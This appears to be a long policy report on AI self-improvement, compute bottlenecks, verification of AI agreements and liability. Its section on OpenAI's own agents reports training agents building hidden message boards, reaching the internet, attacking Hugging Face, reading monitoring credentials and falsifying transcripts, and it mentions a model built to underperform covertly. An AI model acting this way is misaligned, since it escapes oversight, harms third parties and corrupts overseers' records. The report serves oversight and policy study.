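To estimate how fast AI takes on new tasks, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons and data on how long people took on 96 of METR's test tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that only humans could do before. The resulting return is 3.45, well above his threshold of 1. The return on reducing the compute needed for a fixed task is only 1.07, because he estimates that this compute falls about 2.5-fold a year while laboratories' staff grows about 2.4-fold.

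Because the inputs are uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from plausible ranges. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. He is more confident that running costs are the tighter limit, as they were in 80 per cent of the draws. No draw produced an explosion when efficiency gains were in the slowest fifth of their range, but 85 per cent did when gains were in the fastest fifth.

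Tadepalli's condition for accelerating progress does not depend on the number of chips. A laboratory with a tenth as many chips could run a tenth as many automated researchers, so its progress would start more slowly but could still accelerate. However, Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs the researchers, not the compute they would need for training and experiments. Those needs could limit self-improvement to large companies.

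### Whether experiments hold research back

Laboratories use a great deal of compute on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and 90 per cent went to experiments, which included any training that did not directly shape a released model. Other researchers have found similar proportions at Chinese companies. These totals don't show whether a laboratory ran thousands of small tests or a few huge ones. They also don't show that the experiments were necessary, since a company with plenty of chips has less reason to use them sparingly.

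Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers can replace compute. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. The more easily one can replace the other, the more the companies should have shifted towards compute in response.

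The "elasticity of substitution" measures how easily AI researchers can substitute for chips. If it is above 1, a growing supply of AI researchers could keep speeding up progress on a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, the lack of chips eventually limits progress, however many AI researchers there are.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute at 2.58, which suggests that compute would not be a serious obstacle. They then allowed for the possibility that experiments must grow along with the frontier models they are meant to improve, so they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly frontier size. This gave −0.10, which is within the margin of error of zero. If the true value is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing unless they can also run more experiments.

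The data are not enough to determine which calculation is right. Whitfill and Wu had no records of research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training that year. The two may define research differently. A ratio that was wrong by the same factor every year would not change the results, but one that changed over time could change them a great deal. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices in another way, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the dividing line. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

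*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay by Ho and Whitfill, assumes a case between the two, in which compute accounts for about two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, and neither is an absolute limit. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26 per cent. Allowing for this cuts the estimated return to research roughly threefold, to below 1. The same reduction would lower Tadepalli's 1.07 to about 0.36, and even the top of his 95 per cent range, 2.52, to 0.84. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it shows that leaving out experiments greatly affects his estimate.

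### Methods that work best at large scale

Even a good idea may be of little use to someone without a large data centre. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tried to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Its experiments measured how much more compute small language models needed when trained without well-known improvements. Together, the improvements tested accounted for less than a tenfold efficiency gain. Adding published estimates for other improvements brought the total to less than 100-fold.

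Much of the missing progress seems to come from methods whose benefit grows with scale. The main one is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the largest models of 2023 gives the transformer a 352-fold advantage. At that scale, the total gain from all the methods studied is about 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, most of that gain comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. At very small scale, the total gain may be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips over a decade.

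If this pattern continues, rich developers benefit most from new methods, and limiting compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Researchers with few chips might not recognise an important method, because its advantage would be small in their tests. But the test models had at most 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated far beyond the experiments, and they cover only pre-training.

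Alternatively, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories may have found methods that suit enormous training runs because their growing budgets led them to look for such methods. A laboratory that could not get more chips would look for ways to make small runs work better, as universities already do. A cap on compute might then encourage research that makes the cap less effective, which helps explain why MIRI's draft treaty restricts research on efficiency as well as the size of training runs.

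### Reasons to think compute will not be the limit

Tom Davidson makes the opposing case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He starts from a formula that economists use for production with two inputs. If *K* is compute, *L* is the work of human and AI researchers, and both matter equally, then

speed of progress = (½*K*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½*L*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

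where *ρ* measures how well one input can replace the other. Set *K* and the present speed to 1. If *ρ* is negative, then even an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers can raise the speed only to 2<sup>−1/*ρ*</sup>. An estimate of about −0.4 from American manufacturing gives a ceiling of roughly six times the present speed. At −0.2 the ceiling is 32 times, and at −0.1 it is more than 1,000. At zero or above there is no ceiling.

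Davidson thinks a ceiling below ten is implausible. With unlimited AI researchers, a laboratory could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and optimise all its software. A washing machine factory has no comparable way to get more out of its machines. Studies of factories also measure the effect of hiring more workers, whereas AI researchers would become cleverer and faster as well as more numerous. Those studies cover perhaps twofold changes in the ratio of labour to machines, so they are a poor basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold change.

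Davidson also points out that researchers need experiments rather than compute as such. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can reply that only experiments close to frontier size count, and that more efficient algorithms don't let researchers run more of those. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade without slowing progress.

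That answer is partly convincing, and if he is right about the fall, Whitfill and Wu's assumption of a constant ratio is wrong. But total compute and the number of researchers both grew enormously over the same decade. The record therefore shows that progress can continue despite a shortage of near-frontier experiments when other inputs are growing, which is easier than making progress on a fixed stock of chips.

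Davidson's best guess is that *ρ* lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of compute hardly matters until AI has multiplied research labour many thousands of times. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in less than a year without new chips, and calls his argument a rough note. In his simulations with Thomas Houlden, described in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, AI progress averaged over a year could easily be more than three times as fast as before, but not 30 times as fast without a major new approach.

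In practice the stock of chips would grow, because revenue from better AI would pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds this effect to a model of the whole economy. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. No real economy can grow infinitely, so the result is best read as a sign that the feedback could be strong. It also suggests that limiting chip purchases would remove one cause of acceleration.

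### Where outputs are cheap to check

Experiments use so much compute because a researcher often can't tell whether an idea is good without trying it. In some fields, ideas are much easier to check. In *Where Self-Improving AI is the Beginning of Infinity*, Catalini describes an OpenAI model that in 2026 disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points, using methods from a distant branch of mathematics. Mathematicians could check the proof line by line and then build on it. A new business strategy or medical treatment, by contrast, may take years to test, and until then it is hard to tell whether the idea is brilliant or just plausible.

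Software is also easy to check, because a program either passes its tests or fails them. Developers can use the results as rewards in training, so a model that produces checkable work also helps produce its successor's training data. The same is true of many hacking tasks, since an attack on a test network either gets in or doesn't. AI may therefore improve fastest at some of the skills that most worry governments, including hacking.

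Only some AI research can be checked quickly, although Catalini counts it among the easiest fields to check because its results can be tested on benchmarks at once. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work such as making a finished model run faster, where a researcher can measure the result within minutes. Judging a new network design takes much more compute. If the design's advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did, a small test may not be enough to show it. For example, the success that Anthropic's agents had with weak supervisors in inexpensive experiments did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

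Progress soon runs out if AI improves only the parts of training that are easy to improve. Suppose two processes each use half the compute needed to train a model. If AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient and leaves the other unchanged, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Cunningham and colleagues call such an advance a "growth spurt". They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from the broad capabilities that most jobs need. Faster progress in narrow capabilities could transform coding and mathematics well before it had much effect on the rest of the economy.

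In a METR test, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small GPT-2-style model. They found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents' progress curve came from a single run, so a newer or better-organised system might keep finding improvements for longer.

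### Who can afford frontier compute

Very few organisations can match the leading laboratories' spending. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to nearly $40 billion a year. A start-up that spent $1 billion a year could buy about a fortieth as much, and a university group with $10 million about a four-thousandth. Part of Anthropic's compute serves customers, so the gap in research compute is smaller, but nobody outside the company knows by how much.

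If competitive research needed even a twentieth of that budget, it would cost $2 billion a year. Large technology companies, rich governments and a few well-funded developers could pay that. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, rather than customers, have provided most of the laboratories' budgets. A company's place at the frontier can therefore depend on whether investors expect AI to keep improving. It also depends on finding sites for data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

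The compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. If both trends continued, each of the largest runs would use a growing share of the world's AI chips, and compute could become concentrated in fewer large runs. The growth rate for the largest runs is uncertain because companies have published little about their training runs since 2024.

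### What this means for compute rules

If research needs large experiments, governments can slow self-improvement by limiting how much compute each laboratory has, but they would have to count all of it. A cap on the size of single runs would miss a hundred experiments of 10<sup>24</sup> operations each, which together use as much compute as one training run of 10<sup>26</sup>. It would also miss the chips that run AI systems doing research.

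If testing good ideas takes little compute, limits on compute would still slow groups down by restricting how many automated researchers they can run, but would not stop them from taking part. Access to capable models would then matter more than access to chips. According to Catalini, Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5 to perform worse on frontier AI research without telling the user. Such restrictions would not apply to open-weight models.

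Davidson's view that compute becomes a limit only late in an acceleration is the most difficult for regulators, because it implies that a cap on compute could eventually stop the acceleration but would allow its first stages, when safety researchers would have the least time to react.

Current evidence suggests that the compute needed for experiments is a real constraint on self-improvement. Laboratories spend heavily on experiments, and some of the most valuable methods have proved useful only at large scale. The constraint is probably tighter for a small group than for a leading company. But relying on compute limits alone would be unwise, because no laboratory has yet had thousands of very capable AI researchers looking for ways round them.

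Features of the loop other than compute may also be worth regulating. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) compares self-improvement to an epidemic. A number *R* measures how much further improvement each improvement produces, after allowing for the growing difficulty of research. When *R* is above 1, gains build on each other from one generation of models to the next. In the paper's simplest model, adding compute speeds up progress without changing *R*. A cap on compute would therefore slow self-amplifying improvement but not make it die out, unless a shortage of chips also kept good ideas from reaching the next model.

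The time between generations also limits how fast self-improvement can proceed. However much research a laboratory does, the amplification can't grow faster than ln(*R*)/*τ*, where *τ* is the time an improvement takes to increase research ability. If *R* is 1.5, an initial gain takes at least ten months to double when *τ* is six months, and at least 20 months when *τ* is a year. A rule that required long tests before a laboratory used a new model in its own research would therefore slow the loop even without restricting chips.

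Burtsev also shows that laboratories can cross the threshold together when none would do so alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has an *R* of 0.7 from its own work and gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements. Their combined *R* is 1.1, so their progress amplifies itself even though either would slow down in isolation, and inspecting each laboratory separately could miss this.

### Which laboratory data would settle it

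Cunningham and colleagues ask laboratories to publish how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Publishing the number and size of experiments would be just as useful, since it would show whether the 90 per cent at OpenAI went mostly to large runs. Tadepalli most wants better figures on how quickly the compute needed for a fixed task falls, a rate that accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty in his result. Anthropic could publish the tasks behind its automation index, with a rating for each, so that outsiders could measure the automated share of research directly instead of inferring it from time horizons.

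Laboratories could measure the value of compute by giving research teams randomly chosen budgets of chips and labour. Because this is expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. It would be cheaper still to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would be guesses, but better informed than outsiders' guesses.

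The most useful trial for regulators would give some teams many AI agents but few chips, then test their best methods at full scale. If those methods worked as well as the ones found by teams with many chips, limiting experiments would do little to slow self-improvement. If most of them failed, restricting chips would be a much more effective control.

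## Whether outsiders can check what is trained and deployed

Limits on a company's chips, experiments or internal use of new models work only if outsiders can tell whether the company is complying. Outsiders can see much of AI's physical infrastructure, such as chip factories and large data centres. They can see much less of how developers use their chips, and almost nothing of what people do with copied models on their own machines.

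| Stage | Who holds the evidence | What outsiders miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production and sale | Chip makers, dealers and customs officials | Resales, and chips sold before anyone kept track |
| Data centres | Owners, electricity companies and planning offices | Small sites that look like ordinary buildings |
| Large training runs | The developer, and the cloud provider if the developer rents chips | The methods and the purpose of the run |
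| Small experiments | The developer | Nearly everything, because thousands of short jobs share the same chips |
| Internal use of unreleased models | The developer | What the models work on and how closely people supervise them |
| Public services | The developer, its customers and independent testers | Other customers' misuse, and any stronger version the developer keeps for itself |
| Copies on private hardware | Whoever runs the copy | Everything after the download or theft |

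### Finding the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals for verifying an international AI agreement. They divide verification into tracking new chips, finding undeclared old chips, and monitoring what known chips do. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less compute.

New chips are the easiest to track because their supply depends on a few companies. Besides TSMC, these include ASML, the only company that builds the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the three companies that make the fast memory used in AI chips. A registry could record each chip when it leaves the factory and each time it changes hands. Seven of the eight proposals include such a registry.

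Anyone starting a chip registry now would have to find the chips already sold. Using public sources, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. The data centres Epoch had located, all large, held only 15 per cent of the chips.

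Governments could do better, since they can demand sales records and send inspectors. But even if they found 98.5 per cent of existing chips, as Plan A's supporters hope, they would miss about 300,000.

Large data centres are hard to hide. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. One researcher tested a program that searches such images for data centres. It found every site in his sample above 10 megawatts and missed every one below. Electricity companies also notice a steady load of that size, although some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads.

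Smaller sites look much more like ordinary commercial buildings, and there are far more of them. The world has roughly 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, which is enough to power about 100 H100s. These counts cover only buildings known to be data centres.

All this assumes that the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is trying to hide it, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out an undiscovered site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Their estimate that satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 H100s rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

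Some proposed rules cover sites much smaller than satellites can detect. MIRI's draft treaty would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and forbid training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that, 1,000 H100s could exceed the limit in about a month. Satellites would probably miss a site of that size, so the treaty would depend on sales records, informants and its plan to gather chips into monitored buildings.

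### Training in several places

In ordinary training, thousands of chips work on the same model and exchange results after every step, so the developer puts them close together and connects them with very fast links. In distributed training, groups of chips in different places work separately for many steps before combining their results. A company might do this openly because no single site has enough electricity for the training run it wants.

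Distributed training makes verification harder because no one site has to be large. Each electricity company or local inspector sees only one moderately sized data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten name training with little communication between sites as one reason compute thresholds will become harder to maintain.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses limiting the speed of the links between chips as a possible control. Chips with slow links would still be useful for answering customers' questions, but training a large model on them would be hard. Training methods that need less communication weaken this control, because governments have to set the speed limit lower, and eventually the limit gets in the way of ordinary services too.

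Developers still have to get chips, so a rule that counts all the chips a company owns or rents, wherever they are, would work better than a rule about single sites. To apply it, someone would have to combine records from several countries and cloud providers. The rule would not cover training on ordinary consumer hardware, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

### What the chips are doing

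Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can use power consumption and network traffic to learn something about what the chips are doing, without reading the developer's data. During pre-training, the chips work in step for weeks or months. Chips that serve the public get busier when customers are awake. A program could use these patterns to classify workloads as training or inference.

Reinforcement learning makes training and inference harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its training attempting tasks, and each attempt is inference. An AI agent doing research for its developer is also running inference, and from outside the building its work may look the same as that of an agent writing software for a paying customer.

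A large training run is also easy to notice because the developer plans it months ahead and reserves hardware for it, and many employees know about it. Internal research is harder to notice because it consists of many short jobs that can start, stop or move between sites at any time. It has no minimum size, it may produce an idea rather than a new model, and customers will not notice it. To find out whether the agents are improving their successors, a checker has to know what people asked them to do, which means reading some of the company's most secret research.

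Inspectors can check a declared training run by repeating parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model as training proceeds, along with the data and settings used between them. The inspector picks random segments of the run, each from one saved copy to the next, then runs them again and compares the results with the saved copies. If a developer divides a run into 1,000 segments and lies about 20, an inspector who repeats 100 has an 88 per cent chance of testing at least one false segment. This makes it risky to lie about a declared run, but it can't reveal a run on undeclared chips.

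On-chip mechanisms would make a chip record what it does, limit how it communicates or refuse to run without a current licence. Designs exist, but Koopmanschap and Barten think the details and costs still have to be worked out. Many older chips lack the security these mechanisms need. Separate devices that measure a chip's power use and network traffic might cover some of these chips, but nobody knows whether they would cover all of them. As a last resort, an inspector can have the building's power cut off, which is reliable but also stops all permitted work.

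Human inspectors are the closest to ready, since they need permission more than new technology. They can count chips, install cameras and confirm that a machine is switched off, but they would struggle to tell what a particular experiment is for. An employee who works on the experiment knows, and a whistleblower may be the only source of evidence about a company's intentions. But nobody can rely on a whistleblower coming forward, and a small project has fewer people who might.

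*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress, recommends that Congress give CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, at least $84 million a year. It also recommends that intelligence agencies collect more information on AI development abroad, where American inspectors have no right of entry.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible. They acknowledge that law, commercial secrecy and national sovereignty may prevent verification that is technically feasible, and they don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

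### What developers could disclose

Developers hold nearly all the evidence about their internal research, so the simplest way to get it is to ask them. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much compute laboratories give to AI-directed experiments, or on how much of a new model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. They add that outsiders have reason to care about the security of research agents, because anyone who gained control of one could subtly influence the models that the laboratory builds next.

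*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measurements. Some track how far automation has gone, for example by recording how researchers divide their time and how many researchers a company employs. Others track whether people can still supervise the work. A company could list the actions its AI systems may take without human approval, such as starting a training run or changing the code behind its products. It could count the times an AI system tried to sabotage an experiment or hide what it was doing. It could also instruct an AI system to do these things in a controlled test and record how often its monitors caught the attempt.

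No single measurement is enough. Take the share of research spending that goes to compute:

compute share = research compute costs ÷ total research costs × 100

A laboratory that spends $800 million on compute and $200 million on everything else spends 80 per cent of its budget on compute. If its compute bill rises to $1.8 billion and its other spending stays the same, that share rises to 90 per cent. AI agents may have taken over more of the research, or the laboratory may have paid for a bigger training run. A breakdown of compute by use would help distinguish these explanations, because only the first implies a large rise in internal inference.

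Chan and colleagues rate the breakdown of compute as fairly easy to collect but very sensitive commercially, so they suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They consider incidents of AI subversion and the use of AI in high-stakes decisions good candidates for such reports, in addition to the two compute figures.

The numbers could be misleading even if companies reported them honestly. Most measure automation that has already happened. A laboratory could also automate nearly every task but still have to wait for people to do one, such as choosing the direction of research. Automating that last task might speed up progress dramatically but barely change the numbers.

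Chan and colleagues point out that a company could understate its automation for fear that the government would intervene. Outside organisations could run the staff surveys and check some of the figures, but they would need access to the company.

It is also unclear what anyone should do when a figure rises. Anthropic and OpenAI have published some measurements of this kind, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that neither has said what values would trigger limits. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests duties that don't depend on such a value. Developers would have to be able to detect internal agents that seriously misuse compute, for instance by starting unauthorised training runs, and they would have to tell their home governments quickly about potentially catastrophic dangers.

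### What OpenAI could see of its own agents

A developer can tell outsiders only what it knows, and the Hugging Face breach showed that a developer can know less than one would expect. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the sequence of events.

In May 2026, agents that OpenAI was training began leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. OpenAI had not intended them to communicate. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this improvised message board and saw agents reaching the internet, which they should not have been able to do. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to a hacking test in which agents were using the board. They decided they didn't need to stop the test.

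The service failed on 4 July, and the next day staff found that someone had taken control of it. They shut it down, repaired it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the incident managers did not realise that the agents had been communicating. On 8 July agents built another message board and got onto the internet again. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous AI agents had attacked it. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July. It realised that its own agents were responsible only the next day, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

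OpenAI had the first relevant evidence about eight weeks before it understood what was happening, partly because different people held different pieces of the evidence, as they would in any decentralised system of verification. Hugging Face, the victim, detected the attack before OpenAI did. That is some support for having many checkers, but Hugging Face could only see the agents once they had reached its systems.

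OpenAI also says that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. It had switched some safeguards off for these tests to measure what the models could do. So in this case the company was watching internal use less closely than public use, even though it never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

The agents also weakened the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they read 956 secrets stored on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Many verification methods depend on logs, so checkers need copies that the agents can't alter.

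METR's investigation illustrates what outside access can achieve and what limits it. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI invited the researchers back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps.

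But OpenAI chose which dates they could investigate and could remove non-public information from their report. Some of the agents' activity was missing from the data, and there was so much to read that the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also admits that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

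### How much monitoring an agreement needs

Verification doesn't have to catch every violation to be useful. Gan works out how much monitoring would keep two rival countries to a three-year pause. Each country can either keep the pause or secretly advance, and he assumes that each values the outcomes as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other does not respond | 3.2 |
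| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

He builds these values from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two countries share equally if both pause or both advance. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

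Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1.0, although both would prefer 2.5.

Monitoring changes this because a country that discovers a violation in time can restart its own programme, which leaves the violator with only 1.0. If the chance of discovery is *q*, cheating is worth

1.0 × *q* + 3.2 × (1 − *q*)

on average. This equals 2.5, the value of keeping the pause, when *q* is about 32 per cent. A one-in-three chance of discovery is thus enough to deter a government with these values. However, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time.

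Discovery has to come early enough for the other country to respond. Suppose that inspectors discover a continuing violation at an average rate of *m* times a month, and that the other country has *w* months to respond. The chance of discovery in time is 1 − e<sup>−*mw*</sup>, so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch the leader, so the leader has 12 months to respond. The required detection rate is then 0.032 a month, at which a violation would go undiscovered for 31 months on average.

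The countries will pay for monitoring only while it costs less than they gain from the agreement. Each gains 1.5 by pausing instead of racing, and Gan assumes that monitoring costs each of them 27*m*. The most that either will accept is therefore

*m* = 1.5/27 ≈ 0.056

At that rate, deterrence works only if the response time is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

The agreement weakens with time because compute keeps growing while the models stay frozen. A secret programme that starts later has more chips and catches up faster. The time the leader has to respond falls to 8.6 months after a year and to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than either country gains, even if both have kept the agreement and the visible gap between them has not changed.

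Halving the cost of monitoring would allow the agreement to last through month 31.8. By then, only 4.2 months of the pause would remain, too little time for a cheater to catch up before the scheduled restart. If monitoring cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. Slow decisions would also shorten the agreement. If a country took two months to restart after discovering cheating, the limit would move from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

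These dates are not forecasts. Gan acknowledges that he has no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control, and small changes to the assumptions change the result a lot. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up too quickly for the agreement to start at the original cost of monitoring. If both countries also had to do the same amount of safety research, and inspectors could verify it, the agreement would last until month 25.5.

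Under the much higher risks in the AI Futures Project's scenario, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart. Its threat to restart therefore deters nobody until safety research has made racing less deadly, and the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The model also assumes that every reported violation is real, but an inspector might mistake a permitted workload for a forbidden one, and a false alarm could start the race that the agreement was meant to prevent. Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, but in his own example the leader would restart on schedule and still reach the most advanced level first. A cheater would therefore gain only if it could use a temporary lead.

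### Whether partial checks add up

In Gan's model, the discovery rates of independent checkers add together. Five checkers who each discovered violations at a rate of 0.01 a month would have a combined rate of 0.05. That is more than the 0.045 the agreement needs after a year, but less than the 0.054 it needs after 18 months.

Real checkers often rely on the same signs. Suppose that each of five has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a violation. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is

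1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup> ≈ 83 per cent

Now suppose that half of all violations leave no sign that any of the five checkers would recognise, and that each checker notices 60 per cent of the rest. Each still catches 30 per cent overall, but together they catch just under 50 per cent. In this case, replacing one checker with someone who looks at a different kind of evidence would help more than adding several more like the existing five.

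Checkers can also compare records to discover things that none could discover alone. If a chip maker sold a developer 50,000 chips and the developer's data centres report 44,000, someone has to account for the other 6,000. If a site uses far more electricity than its declared work requires, an inspector knows where to go. These comparisons work only if one organisation receives all the records, uses the same names for the same companies and can demand an explanation. They also reveal more about how many chips a developer has than about what it does with them.

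Partial checks could probably add up to good coverage of chips, data centres and large training runs at the largest developers in countries that accept inspection. Covering those developers' internal research would also require people with permanent access to their records and AI agents. Coverage of small hidden sites and copied models would remain poor however many checkers took part, because most checkers would have nothing to inspect. Deterrence also works only on people who decide to break a rule. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so a higher chance of being caught could have prevented the attack only by giving the company more reason to supervise its agents.

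Without waiting for a treaty, governments could test how well outsiders can find data centres. They could ask the owners of data centres of many sizes to take part in secret, then have separate teams look for the sites using satellite images, electricity records or sales records. The teams would first work alone and then pool their evidence. The organisers would record what share of sites the teams found at each size, how long it took and how many ordinary buildings they mistook for data centres.

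The overlap between teams would also help to estimate how many sites everyone misses outside the test. If electricity records identify 60 sites, sales records identify 50, and 30 appear on both lists, the usual estimate of the total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two teams have found 80 different sites between them, so about 20 remain unfound. This estimate assumes the methods are independent. If both tend to find the same large sites, the true number missing is higher. The organisers know how many sites are participating, so they could use those sites to check for this.

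Inside a laboratory, evaluators could extend the controlled test that Chan and colleagues suggest. They would instruct an AI agent to break a rule in a closed environment, without telling the staff who monitor the agent. They would see whether the company's own monitors, the embedded evaluators or the cloud provider noticed, and whether the warning reached someone with the authority to stop the work. They would need to record what that person did next, because OpenAI's staff knew about the message board in June and let the test continue.

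## Who pays for misuse and what that implies for policy

Stopping a test costs the company that runs it, while others may bear the damage if it continues. The same problem arises when a company decides whether to release a model or speed up research. A developer that bears only part of the harm has reason to release models that do more harm than good and to develop them faster than is safe, even if its managers estimate the risks correctly.

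Commey writes a private developer's aim as

profit − *χ* × expected harm

where *χ* is the share of the harm that the developer has to count as its own cost. At 1, the developer weighs harm as heavily as society does. At 0, it ignores harm altogether.

### A tax, a lawsuit and a firm that can't pay

Suppose a developer can release a model now and make a profit of $300 million, or spend six months on better safeguards and make $200 million. If it releases the model now, there is a 1 per cent chance that someone uses it in an attack that does $50 billion of damage. The better safeguards would lower that chance to 0.2 per cent. For simplicity, this example leaves out any benefits to the public.

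| | Release at once | Release with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Profit | $300 million | $200 million |
| Expected harm to others | $500 million | $100 million |
| Net result for society | −$200 million | +$100 million |
| Developer's gain after a tax equal to expected harm | −$200 million | +$100 million |
| Developer's expected gain under liability, with assets of $2 billion | $280 million | $196 million |

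With no tax or liability, the developer releases immediately and earns an extra $100 million. A tax equal to the expected harm makes the safeguards worth their cost. The tax has to depend on the safeguards, because releasing immediately would still be more profitable under a flat charge of $150 million.

The government's estimate of the harm need not be exact. In this example, the developer adds the safeguards if the tax is between a quarter of the true expected harm and twice the true expected harm. If the tax is lower, the developer releases at once without them, and if the tax is higher, the developer releases nothing. That is an eightfold range, but experts' estimates of the chance of a disaster can differ by much more.

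Full liability would have the same effect as an accurate tax, and the government would not have to estimate the risk beforehand. But a developer with $2 billion can't pay for $50 billion of damage. Releasing at once adds only 1 per cent of $2 billion, or $20 million, to its expected costs, so *χ* is 4 per cent and it still skips the safeguards. Liability changes its decision only if its assets exceed $12.5 billion, a quarter of the possible damage. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the amount insurers are willing to cover.

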